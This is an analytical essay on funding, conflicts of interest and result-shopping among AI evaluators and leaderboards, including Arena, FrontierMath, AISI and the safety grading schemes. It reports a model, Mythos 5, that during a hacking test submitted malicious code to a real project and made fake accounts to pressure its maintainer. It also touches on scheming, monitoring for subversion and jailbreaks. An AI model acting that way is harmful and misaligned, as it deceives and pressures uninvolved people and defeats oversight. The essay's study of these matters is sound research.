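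OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. It names METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as organisations whose tests it has used, but doesn't say which of them accepted compensation.

Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government but says neither exists yet.

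| Evaluator | Known sources of money | What developers provide |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, a small EU contract | Free tokens, access |
| Transluce | 38% of 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI | Compute, devices, workspace and access for its OpenAI pilot |
| Apollo Research | Unclear; it also offers a monitoring product | Compute, tools and access for its OpenAI pilot; an offer of payment for earlier tests |
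| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic in 2025 | Access at OpenAI; payment unclear |
| SecureBio | Unclear | Access; an offer of payment from OpenAI |
| Irregular | Investors | Access; an offer of payment from OpenAI |
| Accenture | Business and government clients, including Anthropic | Direct payment and access at Anthropic |
| UK AISI, US CAISI | Taxpayers | Access before release |

### Fees that don't depend on the result

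OpenAI also says that its payments never depend on an assessment's results. If so, it avoids the contingent fees that inflate ratings in Bolton and colleagues' model. But an evaluator that is paid in full for a harsh report may still not be hired again.

A good argument for paying evaluators is that a fixed fee could make some evaluations more rigorous. An evaluator that turns down payment and can't find enough donors may have to run fewer tests. Gujarat's pollution audits show that quality can suffer when a fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, and OpenAI says it wants assessors to have stable funding.

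Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard than OpenAI's statement. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this standard depends on whether one considers the whole firm or only Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the work. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the firm would receive about $200 million a year, less than 1% of its tens of billions in revenue. By the earlier rule, which compares a client's share of income with the chance of exposure, Accenture as a whole would be foolish to risk its reputation for this contract. But Faculty is much smaller, and the contract may matter a great deal to its managers.

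### What refusing fees leaves in place

An evaluator that refuses a developer's fees can still depend on that developer for free compute, access to models and staff, or other business, and through jobs the evaluator's employees have held or may later take there.

Free compute is easy to overlook because it may not appear in an evaluator's accounts. Transluce's policy defines funding as monetary donations or revenue, so its funding percentages leave out compute credits, although Transluce promises to disclose them in the research that uses them. Suppose an evaluator receives $4 million from foundations and $2 million in free compute from a developer. It could truthfully report that none of its revenue came from developers, even though one supplied a third of its resources. The problem is fairly easy to solve for released models, because a donor can pay for the tokens instead.

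Donations can't buy access to an unreleased model, so the argument about having few clients applies to access even when an evaluator charges nothing. Suppose a developer would end an evaluator's access for refusing to soften a report, and that an evaluator caught softening one would lose its donations and its access to every developer's models. The table shows how likely getting caught has to be before refusing is the better choice.

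| Developers giving equally valuable access | If the evaluator has only access to lose | If its donations are worth as much as all its access |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

METR has worked with five developers, but it has agreed embedded assessments with only two, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The table probably overstates the danger, since a developer that shut out a well-known evaluator after a critical report would attract bad publicity. A milder threat, such as less access next time, is more plausible. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AEF-1 standard for being unable to deal with such threats. Probably no disclosure form could, because the evaluator can understand what is at stake without the developer saying anything.

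An evaluator's other business can create a conflict of interest even when the evaluation is unpaid. Accenture runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps businesses and governments adopt AI. A report that damaged trust in Anthropic's models might hurt Accenture's own sales. But Anthropic wouldn't want to lose such a large customer, so Accenture has more bargaining power than a small nonprofit. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) raised similar concerns about private evaluators such as Scale AI, which also supplies training data, and warned that evaluations can be biased even when the evaluator acts in good faith.

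Apollo Research has done joint research with OpenAI, including stress tests of training meant to prevent scheming. Apollo says its current pilot builds on that work, so it may be judging methods it helped refine. The pilot is partly meant to determine whether monitoring would detect a model's attempts at subversion, and Apollo, which offers a monitoring product called Watcher, might benefit from finding that existing tools are inadequate. These two interests could bias its findings in opposite directions, but nothing public suggests that either has done so.

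Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in April 2025 in Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar it from doing the assessment. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so an unfair finding would do Anthropic little good. The conflict would matter more if Goodfire were issuing a public verdict on OpenAI's safety.

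### Staff who move between evaluators and developers

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and job offers. METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer to the question was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required.

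It isn't clear which way that evaluator's interests would have pushed the report. Someone hoping for a job might want to please Anthropic, but a finding that AI greatly speeds up the company's research could please investors while alarming other people. Pollution audits seldom have this problem, because the plant wants a lower reading. A study of bias in AI evaluation would first have to establish which results the developer wanted.

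Bak-Coleman also gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report doesn't mention his recent job at OpenAI. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Family ties raise similar questions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, but outsiders can't know whether anyone was already discussing the appointment while it was under way.

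AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason not to ban everyone with a connection, since a four-year ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who best understand how developers train and monitor their models. But it doesn't justify leaving those connections out of a report, and a declaration like the one PNAS requires would take almost no effort.

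Transluce removes people from evaluations of a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse. METR tells staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict of interest and ask whether publishing them would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. This test is flexible enough to cover marriages and discussions about a job, but METR has to guess how outsiders would react, whereas publishing the details would let outsiders decide for themselves.

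Brundage and colleagues go further and call for cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors in either direction. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period after an assessment is probably more useful than one before it, because it removes assessors' hope of an immediate job offer without excluding people who already know how a developer works.

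### Donors and governments as payers

Donations have also attracted criticism, mainly because so many come from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Its donors have long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the charities that fund many of them, and the billionaires who fund the charities and also invest in AI companies. People also move between these organisations. For example, Page Hedley was a policy adviser at OpenAI and worked for the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a Forum member.

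Bak-Coleman asks whether readers would trust an oil-industry watchdog with comparable ties to BP and Shell. Many probably wouldn't, so such ties probably make it harder for evaluators to persuade a sceptical public. But a map of connections shows who might have influence, not whether they used it. It also treats a foundation grant and an old job as similar ties, although they may affect an evaluator very differently.

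*ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the problem more precisely. It argues that funding has captured an organisation once it weakens the organisation's capacity to produce findings that threaten the funder, even if the organisation has not yet needed that capacity. Its main example is dependence on wealth that comes from Anthropic. This definition is useful for designing safeguards because people can act before a scandal. But it is much less useful for predicting what an organisation will report, since one that is captured in this sense could still report everything honestly.

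The size of the risk to Transluce depends on how its donors would behave. If all the Anthropic employees who gave money in 2025 stopped after a harsh report on their company, Transluce could lose 32% of its revenue, a serious threat comparable to losing a major client. If there are many such donors and they decide separately, each has much less influence, and some may give precisely because they want outsiders to scrutinise their employer. Transluce doesn't publish the number of these donors or the size of the largest gift, either of which would help readers judge the risk. Its percentages also count only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they exclude former employees with valuable shares.

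METR's ban on such gifts is a simpler safeguard, and it may cost METR some funding. METR still receives some of its support through pooled funds, whose original donors are harder for outsiders to trace.

Donors' beliefs may matter as much as their investments. Donors who fear a catastrophe may reward alarming reports, while donors with shares in a developer may prefer reassuring ones. These influences could partly cancel out, but they could also make an evaluator too lenient towards the developer its donors own shares in and too harsh on that developer's competitors.

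Some White House officials and AI executives told Curi that existing safety groups are too closely tied to the leading AI companies. One alternative is businesses such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for its clients. Customers would then replace donors as funders, but those who have already decided to buy a system may also prefer a particular result. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but competitors would have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults.

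Tax funding doesn't by itself make an evaluator neutral, because governments have preferences as well. A government may want AI companies to invest in its country, or want its country's models to look better than a rival's. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, a favourable result would have been awkward for American policy, though that doesn't make its findings wrong. The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers for early access too, and it helps fund METR. If METR and the institute agree about a model, their agreement is therefore slightly weaker evidence than if they had no connection.

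### Has payment made AI evaluations less rigorous?

Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of paid and unpaid AI evaluators, so the prediction that payment lowers rigor is untested for AI. In a fair comparison, both kinds of evaluator would test the same version of a model on the same question, with equal access, time and compute, and would publish every result.

The outside evaluations of GPT-5 are hard to use for comparing paid and unpaid evaluators. Several groups tested the model before release, but OpenAI asked them about different things, including scheming, hacking and whether the model could help plan laboratory work. If the report on scheming was harsher than the report on hacking, the model may have been worse on scheming. Readers also couldn't sort the reports into paid and unpaid ones without knowing who accepted payment.

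Anthropic is in a better position to arrange a comparison. METR takes no money from Anthropic, while Accenture does. Both are getting access similar to an employee's and will assess risks from Anthropic's models. Anthropic could ask each of them to judge separately whether the evidence supports the same 20 safety claims. If they disagreed about six claims, and each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, Accenture would be more favourable on all six by chance only once in 64 comparisons.

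Such a result would show that Accenture was more lenient than METR, but not that payment was the reason, because Accenture also has more business with Anthropic and the two organisations have different expertise. Comparing several paid evaluators with several unpaid ones would give a clearer answer, and comparing the same evaluators under both arrangements would be better still. Transluce could eventually provide some evidence of this kind, since it has done only unpaid evaluations so far but is willing to accept payment.

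Even a good experiment of this kind would measure only the effect of fees. If the paid and unpaid evaluators both needed the developer's permission to continue their work, they might be equally lenient. To measure the effect of access, researchers would need a third group that tested a released model without the developer's help and had no plans to work with the developer.

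## Published findings and leaderboards: what the AI record shows

Without a controlled comparison of paid and unpaid evaluators, the next best evidence is what evaluators have published. A captured evaluator would publish few damaging findings, and a developer that shops for results would publish only its best ones. The public record offers some evidence about both practices, but it omits what evaluators and developers kept private.

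### Damaging findings and how companies responded

The largest count so far is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published in November 2026. They gathered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and split them into separate findings, which they narrowed down in stages.

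| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse, about an identifiable model or developer, and a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
| No specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

A response counted only if the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Of the 179 significant findings, 25 (14%) received such a response.

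The 211 adverse findings are 19% of the total, but that isn't the rate at which models failed tests. The definition excludes findings that can't be tied to a particular model or developer, and findings about harms that developers' frameworks don't cover. One report can also contribute several findings.

Still, evaluators published 211 damaging findings in three and a half years, about five a month, so as a group they are clearly willing to publish bad news. This doesn't show that the evaluators with the most to lose are willing, because the headline figures combine work by organisations that depend on developers for access with work by academics, who can test a released model without asking permission.

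Separating the figures by type of evaluator would not be enough to show which type is more lenient. Suppose 25% of academics' findings were adverse, compared with only 10% of findings from evaluators working with a developer's permission. The second group might be more lenient. But the gap could also arise because academics choose what to study and may not write up tests that a model passed, or because evaluators with early access find problems that the developer fixes before anyone publishes.

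The 86% without a response may overstate how often companies failed to act, because the study measures what they publicly credited rather than what they did. A company might fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attention to it, or replace the model with one that doesn't have the problem. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings without a public response, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%. The public evidence can't show whether they did. A company could also announce a mitigation that doesn't work.

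Even so, public responses matter to readers, because an evaluator that reports a danger and gets no response can't tell them whether the danger remains. Governments have done little to force a response. Belfer Center researchers found some documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, accurate audits changed behaviour mainly at the plants that expected the regulator to punish them. AI developers have had little reason to expect such punishment.

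These figures all omit findings that never became public, including any that a contract kept confidential. Findings about risks inside developers are also scarce because, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes, most third-party evaluations have tested models from the outside. Much of what readers see at a model's launch comes from the developer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal.

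### Arena and the private variants

The best-documented case of something like ratings shopping in AI comes from Arena, a leaderboard website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It began as a university project called Chatbot Arena, and its organisers later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead over its opponent wins about 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

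Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on 2 million of these contests with their own sampling of the site. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model anonymously, saw the scores, and chose which one appeared on the public leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

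These counts are approximate because the researchers identified each anonymous model's maker mainly by asking the model, and models sometimes get this wrong. Their three months of sampling also coincided with Meta's launch, so Meta may look more unusual than it was.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this, and said they had begun the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in surprisingly few contests. Their stake in the outcome is a reason to check the numbers, but unlike most critics, they worked with a company that could submit its own models and observe the results.

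They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good enough to release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. Small score differences can therefore matter a good deal to a developer that wants to announce a high ranking.

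### How much did private testing help?

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from picking the best of many variants, but their figures are inconsistent. They list a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in a summary box, but a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in the main text.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the simulation was unrelated to real Arena scores because the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

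The earlier arithmetic for picking the best of several scores makes these estimates comparable. On average, the best of 10 scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above. Dividing each claimed gain by the matching number gives the standard deviation of scores it implies.

| Estimate | Variants tested | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation |
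|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

The lowest figure is close to what chance would produce. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose strength is already known, the sampling error in a score is about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. The two identical copies had wider margins of error, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 11, so a 17-point gap between them is not unusual. LMArena made the same objection.

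Larger gains are possible if the variants really differ. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true appeal to voters has a standard deviation of 20 points, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 6. The winner will score about 42 points above the average variant, of which about 38 points are real and 3 or 4 are luck. If the 27 variants were identical, the winner would score about 12 points above average, all of it luck. So a large gain from private testing would mostly mean the developer had found a version voters preferred. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best models is good.

 

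But the voters' favourite isn't necessarily the best model for other purposes. Private testing also gives a developer more of Arena users' prompts, which it can use to tailor a model to their tastes. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained three versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. On a test built from Arena prompts, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Its score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

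LMArena objected that the first test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the improvement might not carry over to real votes. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the pattern still looks like what Saeedi and Shourideh call window dressing, because the model improved on the test and not on a broader measure.

Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts that sellers gain most from shopping for ratings when ratings of the same product vary widely. Arena averages thousands of votes, so luck has a fairly small effect on its scores. Many safety tests use far fewer trials, so a developer that could repeat one privately would have more to gain from doing so.

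### Arena's later rules and paid service

Arena has since changed its rules, but its April 2026 policy still lets developers test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. If a developer releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that gives the public early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it.

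Fresh votes are a good way to reduce error due to luck. If Arena pools old and new votes, an error of 11 points after 3,000 votes should fall to about 5.5 after 3,000 more, and to about 1 after 27,000 more. But fresh votes don't remove the advantage of tailoring a model to Arena's users, and the policy doesn't require Arena to publish how many variants a developer tried. Singh and colleagues had asked for that disclosure, along with a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of, for example, three private variants at a time.

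Such a limit would now cost Arena money. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and by June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). According to the investment research firm Sacra, customers pay based on how many contests, votes and prompts they use, so revenue rises when developers test more.

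Arena gets paid whether or not the model does well, so this isn't a contingent fee. LMArena dates its policy on unreleased models to March 2024, 18 months before the paid service, so the fee can't be why private testing began. But the fee gives Arena a reason to keep the policy.

Arena's only direct competitor closed in March 2026. In theory, this gives Arena more reason to protect its reputation but less reason to publish detail. Arena still publishes exact scores. Lizzeri's model fits Arena poorly because developers pay for private analysis, not for a place on the leaderboard, and because the free leaderboard attracts the voters whose opinions Arena sells.

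In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million and released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI can deviate from human values in real use, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). If developers can try many variants of a model privately before appearing on an index like this, readers will need to know how many they tried.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

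The trouble with FrontierMath was that OpenAI, one of the companies being measured, owned most of the questions. The research organisation Epoch AI announced this set of hard mathematics problems in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model with a score of just over 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

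Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and it has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI was still finalising those 50 when it published this account, so they couldn't have been used to check o3's score when OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

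Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked before the announcement in November and received permission shortly before the launch of o3. Even then, it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems, and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays a complaint that they remained uninformed even after o3's launch.

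Epoch AI's explanations differ a little. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, replied to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later said that nothing had stopped it from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if Epoch AI could mention a sponsor but not name it. The contract would then explain why Epoch AI didn't tell the public about OpenAI, but not why it told the mathematicians so little.

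OpenAI's staff denied using the problems to train or guide o3, and nothing on the public record shows that they did. Keeping OpenAI's access secret was still harmful. Much of FrontierMath's appeal was that its problems were unpublished, so AI companies couldn't train on them. Readers who didn't know about OpenAI's access had no reason to treat the company's score differently from anyone else's.

The 50 problems with hidden solutions would reveal serious cheating but not a modest advantage. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI held, its score on the other 50 would have to fall to about 12%, or six correct answers, before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap. Hiding test material also doesn't improve every benchmark. In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, it brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away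 on a few.

Besiroglu apologised, and Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. The new policy didn't change who owned the original problems, and OpenAI had already commissioned harder ones. Disclosure now lets readers allow for the sponsor's influence, but Epoch AI still measures the models of a large client.

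### A critical report by a public agency

The UK AI Security Institute is funded by taxes, so it has no fees from developers to lose. In July 2026 it discovered that models in its hacking tests had acted against real people who weren't involved in the tests. Its first incident report, in August, covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).

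In October AISI (2026) published a fuller account of the most severe case. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute said no real-world harm resulted. In later simulations, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Tests of other companies' models produced similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

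This is an adverse report about a leading developer, but it is weaker evidence of the institute's independence than it looks. The attack reached people outside the institute, so hiding it would have been risky. Anthropic also published its own analysis the same day. The institute's own test had allowed the attack, so the institute had an interest in how much blame fell on the model.

The institute's access to Anthropic's models was also already in doubt, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, as Jones reported. That was not necessarily retaliation for the August report. By October, the institute may not have feared losing access, or it may have thought it had less access left to lose.

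The size of the test also matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. With so few runs, the rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A developer that could run the test five times in private and publish only the lowest rate would expect to report about 14% for the same model.

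A report is stronger evidence that an evaluator is independent when a captured evaluator would have been less likely to publish it. Suppose a reader thinks the institute is equally likely to be independent or captured, and that an independent institute would publish a finding like this 95% of the time. If a captured institute would publish it 70% of the time, because outsiders might reveal it anyway, the report raises the probability of independence only from 50% to 58%. If the finding concerned something only the institute and the developer could see, a captured institute might publish it 20% of the time, and the report would raise the probability to 83%.

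## Grades, risk thresholds and certificates now used for AI

Few readers study an evaluator's full report, let alone its contract with the developer. Most see only a certificate, a letter grade or a single word such as "Critical". Formats range from the coarsest, a certificate that a company either holds or doesn't, to narrative reports that run to dozens of pages. If the theory of coarse grades is right, the coarser formats should come mainly from evaluators that need a company's consent.

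### Certificates

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It is aimed at companies that sell agents, not at the developers of frontier models. One holder sells agents for customer service, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard contains more than 50 controls. An auditor collects evidence once a year, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup that wrote the standard, runs technical tests every quarter. The seller chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit.

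ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages AI. The main audit lasts from three days to more than nine, and the certificate is valid for three years, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditor examines the company's management system rather than how its agents behave, so a well-organised company could hold the certificate and still sell an agent that behaves badly.

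Companies volunteer for both certificates and can correct problems along the way. The AIUC-1 process starts with a search for gaps and typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Most companies that persist will therefore probably pass, and the public is unlikely to hear about the ones that gave up. Farhi and colleagues expect this secrecy about failures when sellers choose their certifier. A certificate also can't help a buyer choose between two companies that both hold it.

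AIUC also sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies paid by issuers, while AIUC's founders argue that they have a reason to be strict because they would have to cover the losses from failures. The fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories had the same reason. But when a certified company has not bought a policy, AIUC risks only its reputation if the agent fails.

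### Five grades for chat systems

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, gives chat systems one of five grades. MLCommons sends each system thousands of hazardous requests and uses other AI models to count the answers that break its rules. Most grades depend on how that count compares with a reference built from the two best-performing small models that anyone can download. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the cut-offs and the results for 15 systems, most of them from 2024.

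| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | 0 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share | 4 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share | 8 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 2 |
| Poor | More than 3 times | 1 |

Two of these systems picked at random have a two-in-three chance of having different grades, so the scale does separate them. But only the top grade is an absolute standard. Suppose a system and the reference both break the rules in 2% of answers, which earns the system a Good. If better small models later cut the reference's share to 1%, the system will drop to Fair without having changed. MLCommons warns that a good grade means low risk compared with the reference, not the absence of risk.

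The grade also depends on how the model is set up. Mistral Large earned a grade of Fair when MLCommons tested it through Mistral's ordinary service, and Good when a filter checked its answers. A customer who saw the Good grade but bought the version without the filter would get the less safe product.

Frontier models may be bunching near the top of the grading scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that several were graded Very Good or Good under normal use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. MLCommons has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks but removes the models' names from the results, as it does for any benchmark still in development. The anonymity can't be a condition of access, because the draft focuses on models that anyone can download and test.

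In February 2026, MLCommons announced a planned Risk Label and a paid service that lets developers use private practice tests to tune a model before an official test (MLCommons 2026). Practice may make models safer, or only better at the test. If developers can also take the official test repeatedly and publish only their best result, the label will have the same weakness as Arena's private variants, so it should show how many times the developer took the test.

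### Letter grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. Seven outside experts assess nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. A company that ignores the institute's survey still gets a grade, because most of the evidence is public.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
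| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Overall grades differ for 31 of the 36 pairs of companies. Grades for existential safety, which covers how companies plan to keep control of far more capable AI, differ for only 20 pairs because six companies fail. These grades are still useful for judging whether the industry is ready, but not for choosing among those six.

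The Future of Life Institute publishes numerical scores as well as letter grades, which helps readers see how close a company came to a different grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ by 0.02. If one of the seven experts had graded the company one step higher in every area, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

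The 2026 AI Safety Index fits the prediction that evaluators who don't need the labs' permission will publish finer grades, and more bad ones. But it can only grade what outsiders can see. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

The nonprofit SaferAI rates the maturity of companies' risk management. Buck classes these ratings as judgments of preparedness, or whether a developer is on track to handle later risks. A grade for current risk needs fewer assumptions about the future, but Buck expects current risks to look trivial until shortly before they become severe. A grade for preparedness could warn of danger earlier, but it would rely on contentious forecasts.

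### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the Zero Energy test

Developers also grade their own models. Their safety frameworks describe levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level requires. The cut-offs are often defined in words instead of numbers, and the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make them more measurable. A vague cut-off lets a developer decide, after seeing the results, that its model falls just below it.

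SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards before the release of a model rated "Critical" for hacking ability. This gives OpenAI a reason to avoid the rating, but OpenAI also has a reason to want it, because it advertises a very capable model.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating when it launched the model in November 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute then published its own tests. The tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Constantin (2026) reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

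| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute concluded that the results support a Critical rating for both Astra models. Reporting only a pass or fail would have hidden the fact that the newer model needed little more than a third of the time and money that the older one did. Readers can also judge from the run counts how much luck might matter. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be alarming.

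Readers also need the detail to see what the rating leaves out. The institute tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but much weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version.

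OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at the higher rate, an attacker who could make five independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 36% of the time.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real systems, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none of the hardest. A security team would learn from this that the model still has limits and that the labels "medium" and "hard" don't rank the challenges very well.

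In theory, the institute should have published less detail, because it needed OpenAI's help to test the model before release with its safeguards off. It may have published more because taxes pay for its work. OpenAI also had little to lose, since it had already rated the model Critical itself. A better test of the theory will come when the institute thinks a model has crossed a threshold and the developer disagrees.

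### Detailed findings without company names

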